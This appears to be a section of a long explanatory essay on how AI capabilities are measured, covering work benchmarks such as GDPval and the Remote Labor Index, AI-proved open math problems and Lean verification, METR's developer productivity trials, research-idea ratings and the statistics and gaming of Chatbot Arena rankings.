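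The Center also tested the assumption behind METR's time horizon, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. It was false on these projects, where the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had spent. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time horizon may work well for software, where METR developed it, but a freelancer can't use it to predict which projects an agent will complete.

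### Why GDPval gave such different results

OpenAI released GDPval, another test of professional work, in the same year as the Remote Labor Index. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, chosen from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

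In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of GDPval's comparisons with professionals' work and tied 14%. The usual headline figure, 74%, adds the two. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index was then about 4%. Whether a reader thought AI had caught up with professionals or had hardly begun to would have depended on which of the two benchmarks they had read about.

Different scoring rules can hardly explain the gap between 74% and 4%. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The Remote Labor Index is stricter because it also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work. An expert may prefer the AI's quote because the human's was careless, although neither was fit to send. A model can also match professionals on average but do much worse on a quarter of the tasks, which a client would notice.

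The amount of context doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either, since both give the agent everything it needs and nothing irrelevant. Length alone probably made little difference. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took experts 29 hours and GDPval's tasks about seven, but within the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for the models.

The most likely explanation is the type of work. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, and the agent usually delivers a document or a spreadsheet. Evaluators had to judge each Remote Labor Index result by looking or listening, so the index is full of video, 3D models and architectural drawings. Models are weaker at these, and the harness ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the agents also had to use less capable substitutes. The early successes on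 the index also support this explanation, because several were in writing, data collection and web graphics, which are closer to GDPval's tasks than 3D modeling is.

The origin of the tasks may have contributed. Clients had paid for the freelance projects before they were used as a test, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test and may have left out complications that a real client would have caused. About 5% of GDPval's tasks also ask for a forecast or analysis as of a date that has since passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened, which the human expert couldn't do.

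Context and standard are more likely reasons than file type why models that do well on GDPval fail Epoch AI's tasks. There, models had to find what they needed in a workspace and meet every requirement of a particular employer, not just produce a document that an expert preferred to a competing one. The type of file can't explain the failures, because although Epoch AI's tasks include graphics, most involve reports, data and experiments, which are similar to GDPval's.

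APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, falls between the two. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts about two hours each. The agent has to work in folders that also contain duplicate files and unfinished projects for other clients. In February the best model scored 30%, far below the 74% on GDPval, although the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter and their answers mostly plain text. The clutter probably explains part of the gap. But Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and a model graded the answers against a rubric, so we can't tell from these scores how much the clutter matters.

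Ho criticised GDPval on different grounds. Models reached the human level on it soon after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained small, so he concluded that the benchmark had failed as an early sign of automation. But companies can take years to adopt a tool that works, so the effect could be small even if GDPval were accurate. The failures on Epoch AI's tasks are better evidence against GDPval as a sign of automation, because the agents were given the work and did it badly, which slow adoption can't explain.

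OpenAI didn't present GDPval as a test of whole jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the company's view that most jobs are more than a set of tasks that someone can write down. On that reading, the 74% figure means that AI can often produce a good document when somebody has already decided what it should contain. This is compatible with everything Epoch AI found.

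Test makers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues object to choosing them by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They think the best models already cost too much to be worth using for many tasks. Their own benchmark therefore covers fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would be a poor choice for a city government that wants to know whether AI can answer its residents' letters.

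### Few tasks, marked by hand

A test with 11 tasks can miss a low success rate. A model that could meet Epoch AI's standard on one task in five would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 11. The October result rules out a model that could do most of the work, but not one that could do a tenth of it. Each model also had only one attempt, so a failure might have been bad luck.

Adding tasks takes a lot of time because people have to mark the work. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, so having three of them mark all 240 projects takes about 137 hours of evaluators' time per model. The Center tried a model judge instead, but it reported success rates for the newest models that were more than twice as high as the human evaluators'. Human evaluators might also miss mistakes when they spend 11 minutes on work that took a professional several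 days. A real client might find those mistakes a month later, for example when a builder starts using a floor plan.

The MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected far more ratings, with over 60,000 from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. That was enough to look for sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. The study found little sign of any, and instead found steady improvement across most kinds of work. It could cover so many tasks because all of them were text-based and of a kind that a language model could attempt, which excludes the ring, the advertisement and much of what Epoch AI's new hires do.

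Quality also depends on who is judging. Epoch AI has firm views about charts and Ho about prose, and another employer might have accepted some of the work they rejected. The Remote Labor Index reduces the effect of personal taste by having evaluators imagine a reasonable client. But the standard is the professional's own work, which passes by definition, and nobody knows how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. If a second freelancer would succeed on, say, 70% of the projects, Fable 5's 15.8% should be compared with 70%, not 100%.

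The results also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI published its summary of the October test on the 26th, and two weeks later Anthropic released a successor to one of the two leading models. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index more than tripled between February and the summer. If a company decided in February not to use AI for freelance design because it failed 96% of the time, its evidence would have been out of date about five months later.

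Ho's original test is much easier to repeat. He spent no more than an hour on each task, and he needed no panel of evaluators because he already knew what he would accept. He suggested that people in other fields try the same thing. An architect who asks each new model to draw last month's floor plan will learn little about AI in general, but will probably find out that a model can draw floor plans for that office before any benchmark shows it.

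## What does solving unsolved problems show?

An unsolved mathematical problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, and a computer can check a proof step by step. By contrast, questions from a test with an answer key may have leaked into a model's training data, and a freelance project needs a person to judge the result. AI systems solved many previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, including some famous ones.

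### A conjecture from 1991

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture this never lasts long, so they are usually far less concentrated than in the worst case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the history. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, a related problem about how small a shape can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The key to the proof is a new equation that is not part of the problem itself.

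The models had to prove a statement that mathematicians had already written out exactly, so they didn't have to work out what Sogge wanted, and judging their success didn't depend on taste. In that respect, the local smoothing problem is more like an AIME problem than the questionnaire pilot, although it is far harder.

A day later OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, so it catches gaps that a human referee might miss in a long proof.

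Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. If someone left out a condition and made the theorem easier, Lean would still accept the proof. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people therefore have to check what the statement says. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. For example, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page OpenAI paper about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement of the paper's main theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's shared library.

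A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes this claim from the one Lean accepted.

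People still had to make sense of the local smoothing proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains, but when a model writes the proof, there may be nobody who understands it.

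Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how this work went for another OpenAI result from October, which rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, a possible irregularity in the behaviour of prime numbers. Andrew Granville and other number theorists had tried to rule them out for decades. Within weeks, mathematicians posted simpler proofs, one only three pages long. AI also helped produce these proofs. Ben Green of Oxford got his version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and says the proof contains no human originality.

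### Could the models have found the answers somewhere?

A list of unsolved problems can include solved ones if nobody has updated it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had found solutions in published papers (retold in Live in the Future, 2026). Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

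The same mistake is very unlikely with local smoothing. Specialists were publishing on special cases as recently as 2025, and they would have known about a full proof. Memory is an even less likely explanation for another result that OpenAI announced at the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that certain logic puzzles take exponentially more time to solve as they grow. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's system proved it false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*), and Lean has checked the proof. A model repeating what it had read would have been much more likely to say the hypothesis was true.

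The models build on published ideas. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games and left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model later proved. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* notes that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. Human mathematicians work like this too, so it doesn't count against the model.

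Outsiders find it harder to tell how much human help a model had. In *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, Frieder and Hart (2025) warned that this would become a problem with long-running systems that few people can use. They proposed that evaluators register a test's conditions, including its time limit, before the test starts.

When Lean has checked a proof of an unsolved problem, the scoring link in Kane's chain is close to certain, and it is implausible that the AI had already seen the answer. The later links, from this result to other problems and other kinds of work, need separate evidence.

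### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

Suppose one laboratory's model solves 300 of the 600 open problems it tries, and another's solves 300 of 30,000. Both laboratories can publish 300 correct proofs, and readers who see only the proofs can't tell the models apart. But the first model succeeds half the time and the second 1% of the time. If a mathematician gives each model ten new problems of the same kind, the first will solve about five, while the second has about a 10% chance of solving even one.

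Both models can do mathematics that nobody had done before, and the 29,700 failures don't change that. But the failures matter for predicting what will happen with the next problem, and they raise the cost of each solution. If every attempt costs $500, a solution costs an average of $1,000 from the first model and $50,000 from the second.

Laboratories have gradually disclosed more about failed attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". *OpenAI, updated*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. The blogger, a number theorist, didn't know how reliable the source was. One reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unreleased results, which would make the true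 rate higher.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000. The 372 problems are about 9.3% of that total, but they include partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems tried. About 42% of the 372, or 4% of the problems tried, came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

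Solving 6% of major open problems is extraordinary, since most mathematicians never solve one. It is also much lower than the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both figures may be accurate if the earlier list contained easier problems. A success rate depends on both the model and the list of problems, so it applies only to similar problems.

The number of problems also differs from the number of attempts, since a model may try each problem several times. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These figures describe the successes and leave out how some of the most famous proofs were produced. The zeta function theorem did not come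 from the standard procedure, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down.

Outsiders couldn't measure the rate themselves because OpenAI had not released the model. AGMAI received over 600 replies from mathematicians about how laboratories should release such results, and it asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models.

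### Fixing the list in advance

An outsider can avoid counting only successes by choosing the problems before anyone tries them. The First Proof challenge did this in February 2026 with ten research problems from leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten. The organisers also ran their own trials with models including GPT-5.2 Pro. According to The Sociable, the models produced a confidently worded proof for every problem, but experts judged only two of the proofs correct. If the organisers had published only those two, the models would have looked far more reliable than they were.

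The problems in First Proof already had solutions, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of 50 problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a short program can check one in a moment. Epoch AI wrote such a program, which it calls a verifier, for each problem.

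Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the headline proofs of 2026 as an "existence proof", meaning they show AI can make major contributions to mathematics but leave other questions open. The FrontierMath benchmark is meant to help answer some of these, including how significant the solved problems are, so mathematicians rated the problems' importance beforehand. Each model gets four runs per problem, with a web search tool, programming tools, and an output limit of one million tokens per run. Epoch AI adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it. If a model solves three of the 50 problems, readers know it failed on the other 47 with four tries at each.

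The list has changed since the pilot version, sometimes in response to AI solutions. The first problem AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* explains that Brian had tried to solve it several times and had said in advance that a solution would be publishable. In July Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. For a similar reason, it had already removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution. Both decisions may be right, but if a problem looks less notable once AI has solved it, removing such problems will make the models look worse than they are.

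Epoch AI also had to decide whether to credit humans or AI for a solution. When a team solved one of the problems with AI's help, a member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution, then in September introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases. These solutions come from outside Epoch AI's own runs, so nobody knows how many attempts they took. In June, Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which removed some of the information that makes a fixed list valuable.

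The verifiers limit the benchmark to problems whose answer is an object that a program can test, such as a matrix or a curve. The local smoothing conjecture would not fit, because its solution is an argument about infinitely many cases.

### From proofs to work that no program can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they are not dismissing the proofs. Their view implies that a proof of local smoothing is weak evidence that the same model could plan the questionnaire pilot.

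One reason to expect such a gap is that a checker lets a system throw away its failures. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. If it makes 100 attempts and Lean checks them all, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 100 attempts at random still has a 2% chance of getting a good one. The manager who wants a pilot study has the same problem unless she can recognise the best of 100 plans, and reading them would take her longer than writing her own. Checkers also make reinforcement learning easier for both proofs and code.

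People who think the skill carries over can point to how the models were trained. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the small team behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad system used general training methods that it thought could improve reasoning in many fields. On the hardest problem, the system reported that it had no solution instead of making up a plausible one, which would be just as useful in a research report. This is the developers' account on an investor's website, and it describes what the methods were meant to do more than what they achieved outside mathematics.

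The proofs themselves provide better evidence. Nobody tells a mathematician which approach to try or when to abandon it, so the search for a proof is open-ended even though the goal is exact. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* listed three important activities that its tests could not measure: making interesting conjectures, generalising existing results, and applying techniques from one field to an apparently unrelated one. AI has done the last two. The local smoothing proof extends known special cases to every dimension. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used number theory to disprove a geometry conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An expert quoted by The Decoder said this approach had more to offer than mathematicians had suspected.

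The proofs are much weaker evidence that AI can choose which questions to work on. Erdős and Sogge had already decided what was worth proving, and other mathematicians had spent decades confirming their judgment. In a February roundup of research news, Anthropic (2026) suggested that evaluation will have to move from solving problems to deciding which problems to solve. METR tested models on a task of that kind, designing AI evaluations, and they produced nothing its staff would use.

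The gap is clearly large. In the same autumn that AI settled Kakeya, the best public models failed every task in Epoch AI's test of its own office work, although OpenAI used an internal model for many of the proofs and nobody has reported how that model does on office work. Whether the gap is growing is less clear, because there is no common scale for mathematical proofs and office work. Scores on open-ended work have also risen, for example from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in less than a year. Researchers could instead measure the delay between when models can do a checkable version of a job and when they can do the full job. For example, if models could fix well-described bugs in 2025 and maintain whole projects in 2027, the delay would be two years. If the gap is growing, the delays should be longer for later skills, but nobody has yet measured enough of them to show a trend.

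### Who saw it coming?

When Epoch AI launched the pilot of its open problems benchmark in early 2026, it judged from recent scores that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It was right about the direction. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, discussed AI's prospects in mathematics. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), they expected AI to help with the many lesser-known problems whose solutions are easy to check, while frontier research would still depend on human judgement. The unit distance result came 11 weeks later. By September, the pace of progress had surprised even OpenAI's own mathematicians, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

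Some of the earlier pessimism was accurate about the models of the time. In August 2025 Frieder and Hart gave 16 models one try each at a short algebra problem that 60 members of the public reported solving. All 16 failed, and Frieder and Hart concluded that the models' reasoning was brittle. Yuen gave his own open problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress, and about a month later he heard that an OpenAI model had proved it. His impression of GPT-5.5 may have been correct, but it didn't apply to the stronger model, which he had no way of trying.

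The FrontierMath benchmark had a different weakness. Its original problems have known answers, so even a perfect score shows only that a model can solve what its examiners have already solved. The score can therefore understate the ability of a model that can go further. In METR's study of code, by contrast, automated tests made the models look better than the maintainers thought they were. Anyone who discounted every impressive score because of that study would have been even more surprised by what happened in mathematics.

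## How far can experts' impressions be trusted?

Henry Yuen formed his impression of GPT-5.5 by giving it a problem he knew well. People who use AI every day form impressions of how good a piece of work looks, how much the AI helped them, and what AI can do in general. Researchers can check an impression of quality by putting the work to use, and an impression of helpfulness by timing people with and without AI. Impressions of general ability are harder to check because they cover tasks nobody has tried yet.

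### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

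Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

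METR calculated the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. It also adjusted for difficulty, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers had overestimated the AI's help by 22 percentage points.

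Outside experts were further off. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. METR's figure comes from the times they reported for each task, which contradicted their overall impression.

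Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that the developers knew their projects well and that much of this knowledge wasn't written down, so the AI couldn't use it.

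The trial covered 16 people working on large, mature projects with tools that are now well out of date. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects. The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but the 39-point gap between what participants believed and what was measured is a reason to doubt anyone's unaided estimate of how much time AI saves them.

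### When people won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they kept some tasks out of it to avoid doing them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to developers' reluctance.

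Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 15% of the total time. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving. For this reason, METR thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

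Some of this selection had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large open-ended jobs because they were hard to write up as neat tasks, although AI might have helped more with them. We can therefore learn little about open-ended work from the best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers.

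However, the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A manager might reasonably ask programmers which jobs to give to AI but ignore their estimates of the hours saved.

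Researchers can get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI. The goal was also unusually clear, because a script's speed is easy to measure.

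People report much larger gains than the trials have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on jobs that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though the project hardly needed one.

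METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the 2025 trial and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could also be overrepresented.

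### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Judging a research idea is similar to judging the questionnaire pilot, because there is no answer key and a good plan can still fail. In an earlier study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 79 reviewers rated research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They judged the AI's ideas more novel and also gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

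Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of those ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the topics that person had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code.

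| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant.

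The human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the second reviewers can't simply have been harsher. Poor execution is a better objection, since people who worked on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, against 113 for the human ideas. However, the reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

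The reviewers' comments suggest why the proposals had looked so good. Many of the first reviewers assumed the proposed method would work, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The second reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, or when the researchers had compared it only with weak ones. Six of the AI's proposals also included studies with human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. An AI can easily add such a study to a proposal, and it makes the proposal more exciting. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result, though.

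For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting even tended to produce papers rated less exciting. A laboratory that used such ratings to pick the best few of a model's proposals might have done little better than choosing at random.

Rating ideas one at a time can also hide a lack of variety, because a reviewer who reads three proposals can't tell whether a model keeps making the same kind of suggestion. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human papers.

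Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, and the ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could propose in biology. But it is still relevant that blind ratings by qualified people changed so much once there were results to read.

### Judging general ability from demonstrations

In March 2023 Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They worried that the model had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they made up new tasks. They asked it to prove, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, and to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The results impressed them, and they concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early,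 incomplete form of AGI. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

The demonstrations were good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat its training data, but poor evidence of how often it would succeed. The same paper reports a small test of 100 sums of the form 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with all four numbers below 10. GPT-4 got 58% right when it had to answer immediately. Nearly everyone who can write a proof in verse can do this arithmetic, so someone who had seen only the proof would have had little reason to test the arithmetic.

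Outside researchers couldn't repeat the tests either, because the version that Microsoft's researchers used was never released. Others can at least try Fable 5.2, the model that Mollick judged to be "almost" AGI.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, replaces one team's demonstrations with the preferences of a huge number of users. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how it works. A user types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer or calls it a tie. The site then estimates a rating for every model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players in sports. On the scale the Arena uses, it can be written as

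P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If they are equal, each wins half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never met. This requires that the votes are a fair sample and that preferences are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C.

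The top model is therefore the one whose answers people prefer when they read them. Voters rarely face the consequences of their choice. In the questionnaire example, a voter might choose the longer, better organised plan without noticing that forty respondents are too few.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking's operators, LMSYS (now called Arena), questioned why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. They added terms for style to the formula, so that if longer answers tend to win, a model gets less credit for winning with a longer one. This changed the ranking, and they found that length mattered most, while headings, lists and bold type had much smaller effects. They later made a similar correction for emojis and cheerful language.

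It is hard to know how much to correct for style. A long answer may win because voters like long answers, or because it includes a step the user needed. In the second case, treating length as style would make the model's score too low. Arena acknowledges the same difficulty with cheerfulness, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

### Picking the best of 27 models

Singh and colleagues studied two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

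Every rating includes some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. If a company tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating, that rating was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

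Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the highest of many ratings benefits from that noise. The two sides disagree about how much it can gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to about 52%, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

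Arena is right that luck matters less with more votes, and that picking a better version is a real improvement. But a version can also win because it suits the voters' tastes, and more votes don't remove that advantage. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4, and Arena later said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison thought that Arena, in its first replies to the paper, avoided the paper's most interesting point, that companies could choose the winner from dozens of models and hide the other scores.

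Companies can also learn voters' tastes from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the data, and 83 open-weight models about 30%. When they trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

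Neither side is neutral, since Singh works at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that every company may test privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, Arena would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Why careful people misjudge AI

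People who write badly have often thought badly, so readers use the writing as a quick check on the content. But language models write fluently even when they are wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI judges catch the errors, but it did not significantly improve the ratings of ordinary people recruited online.

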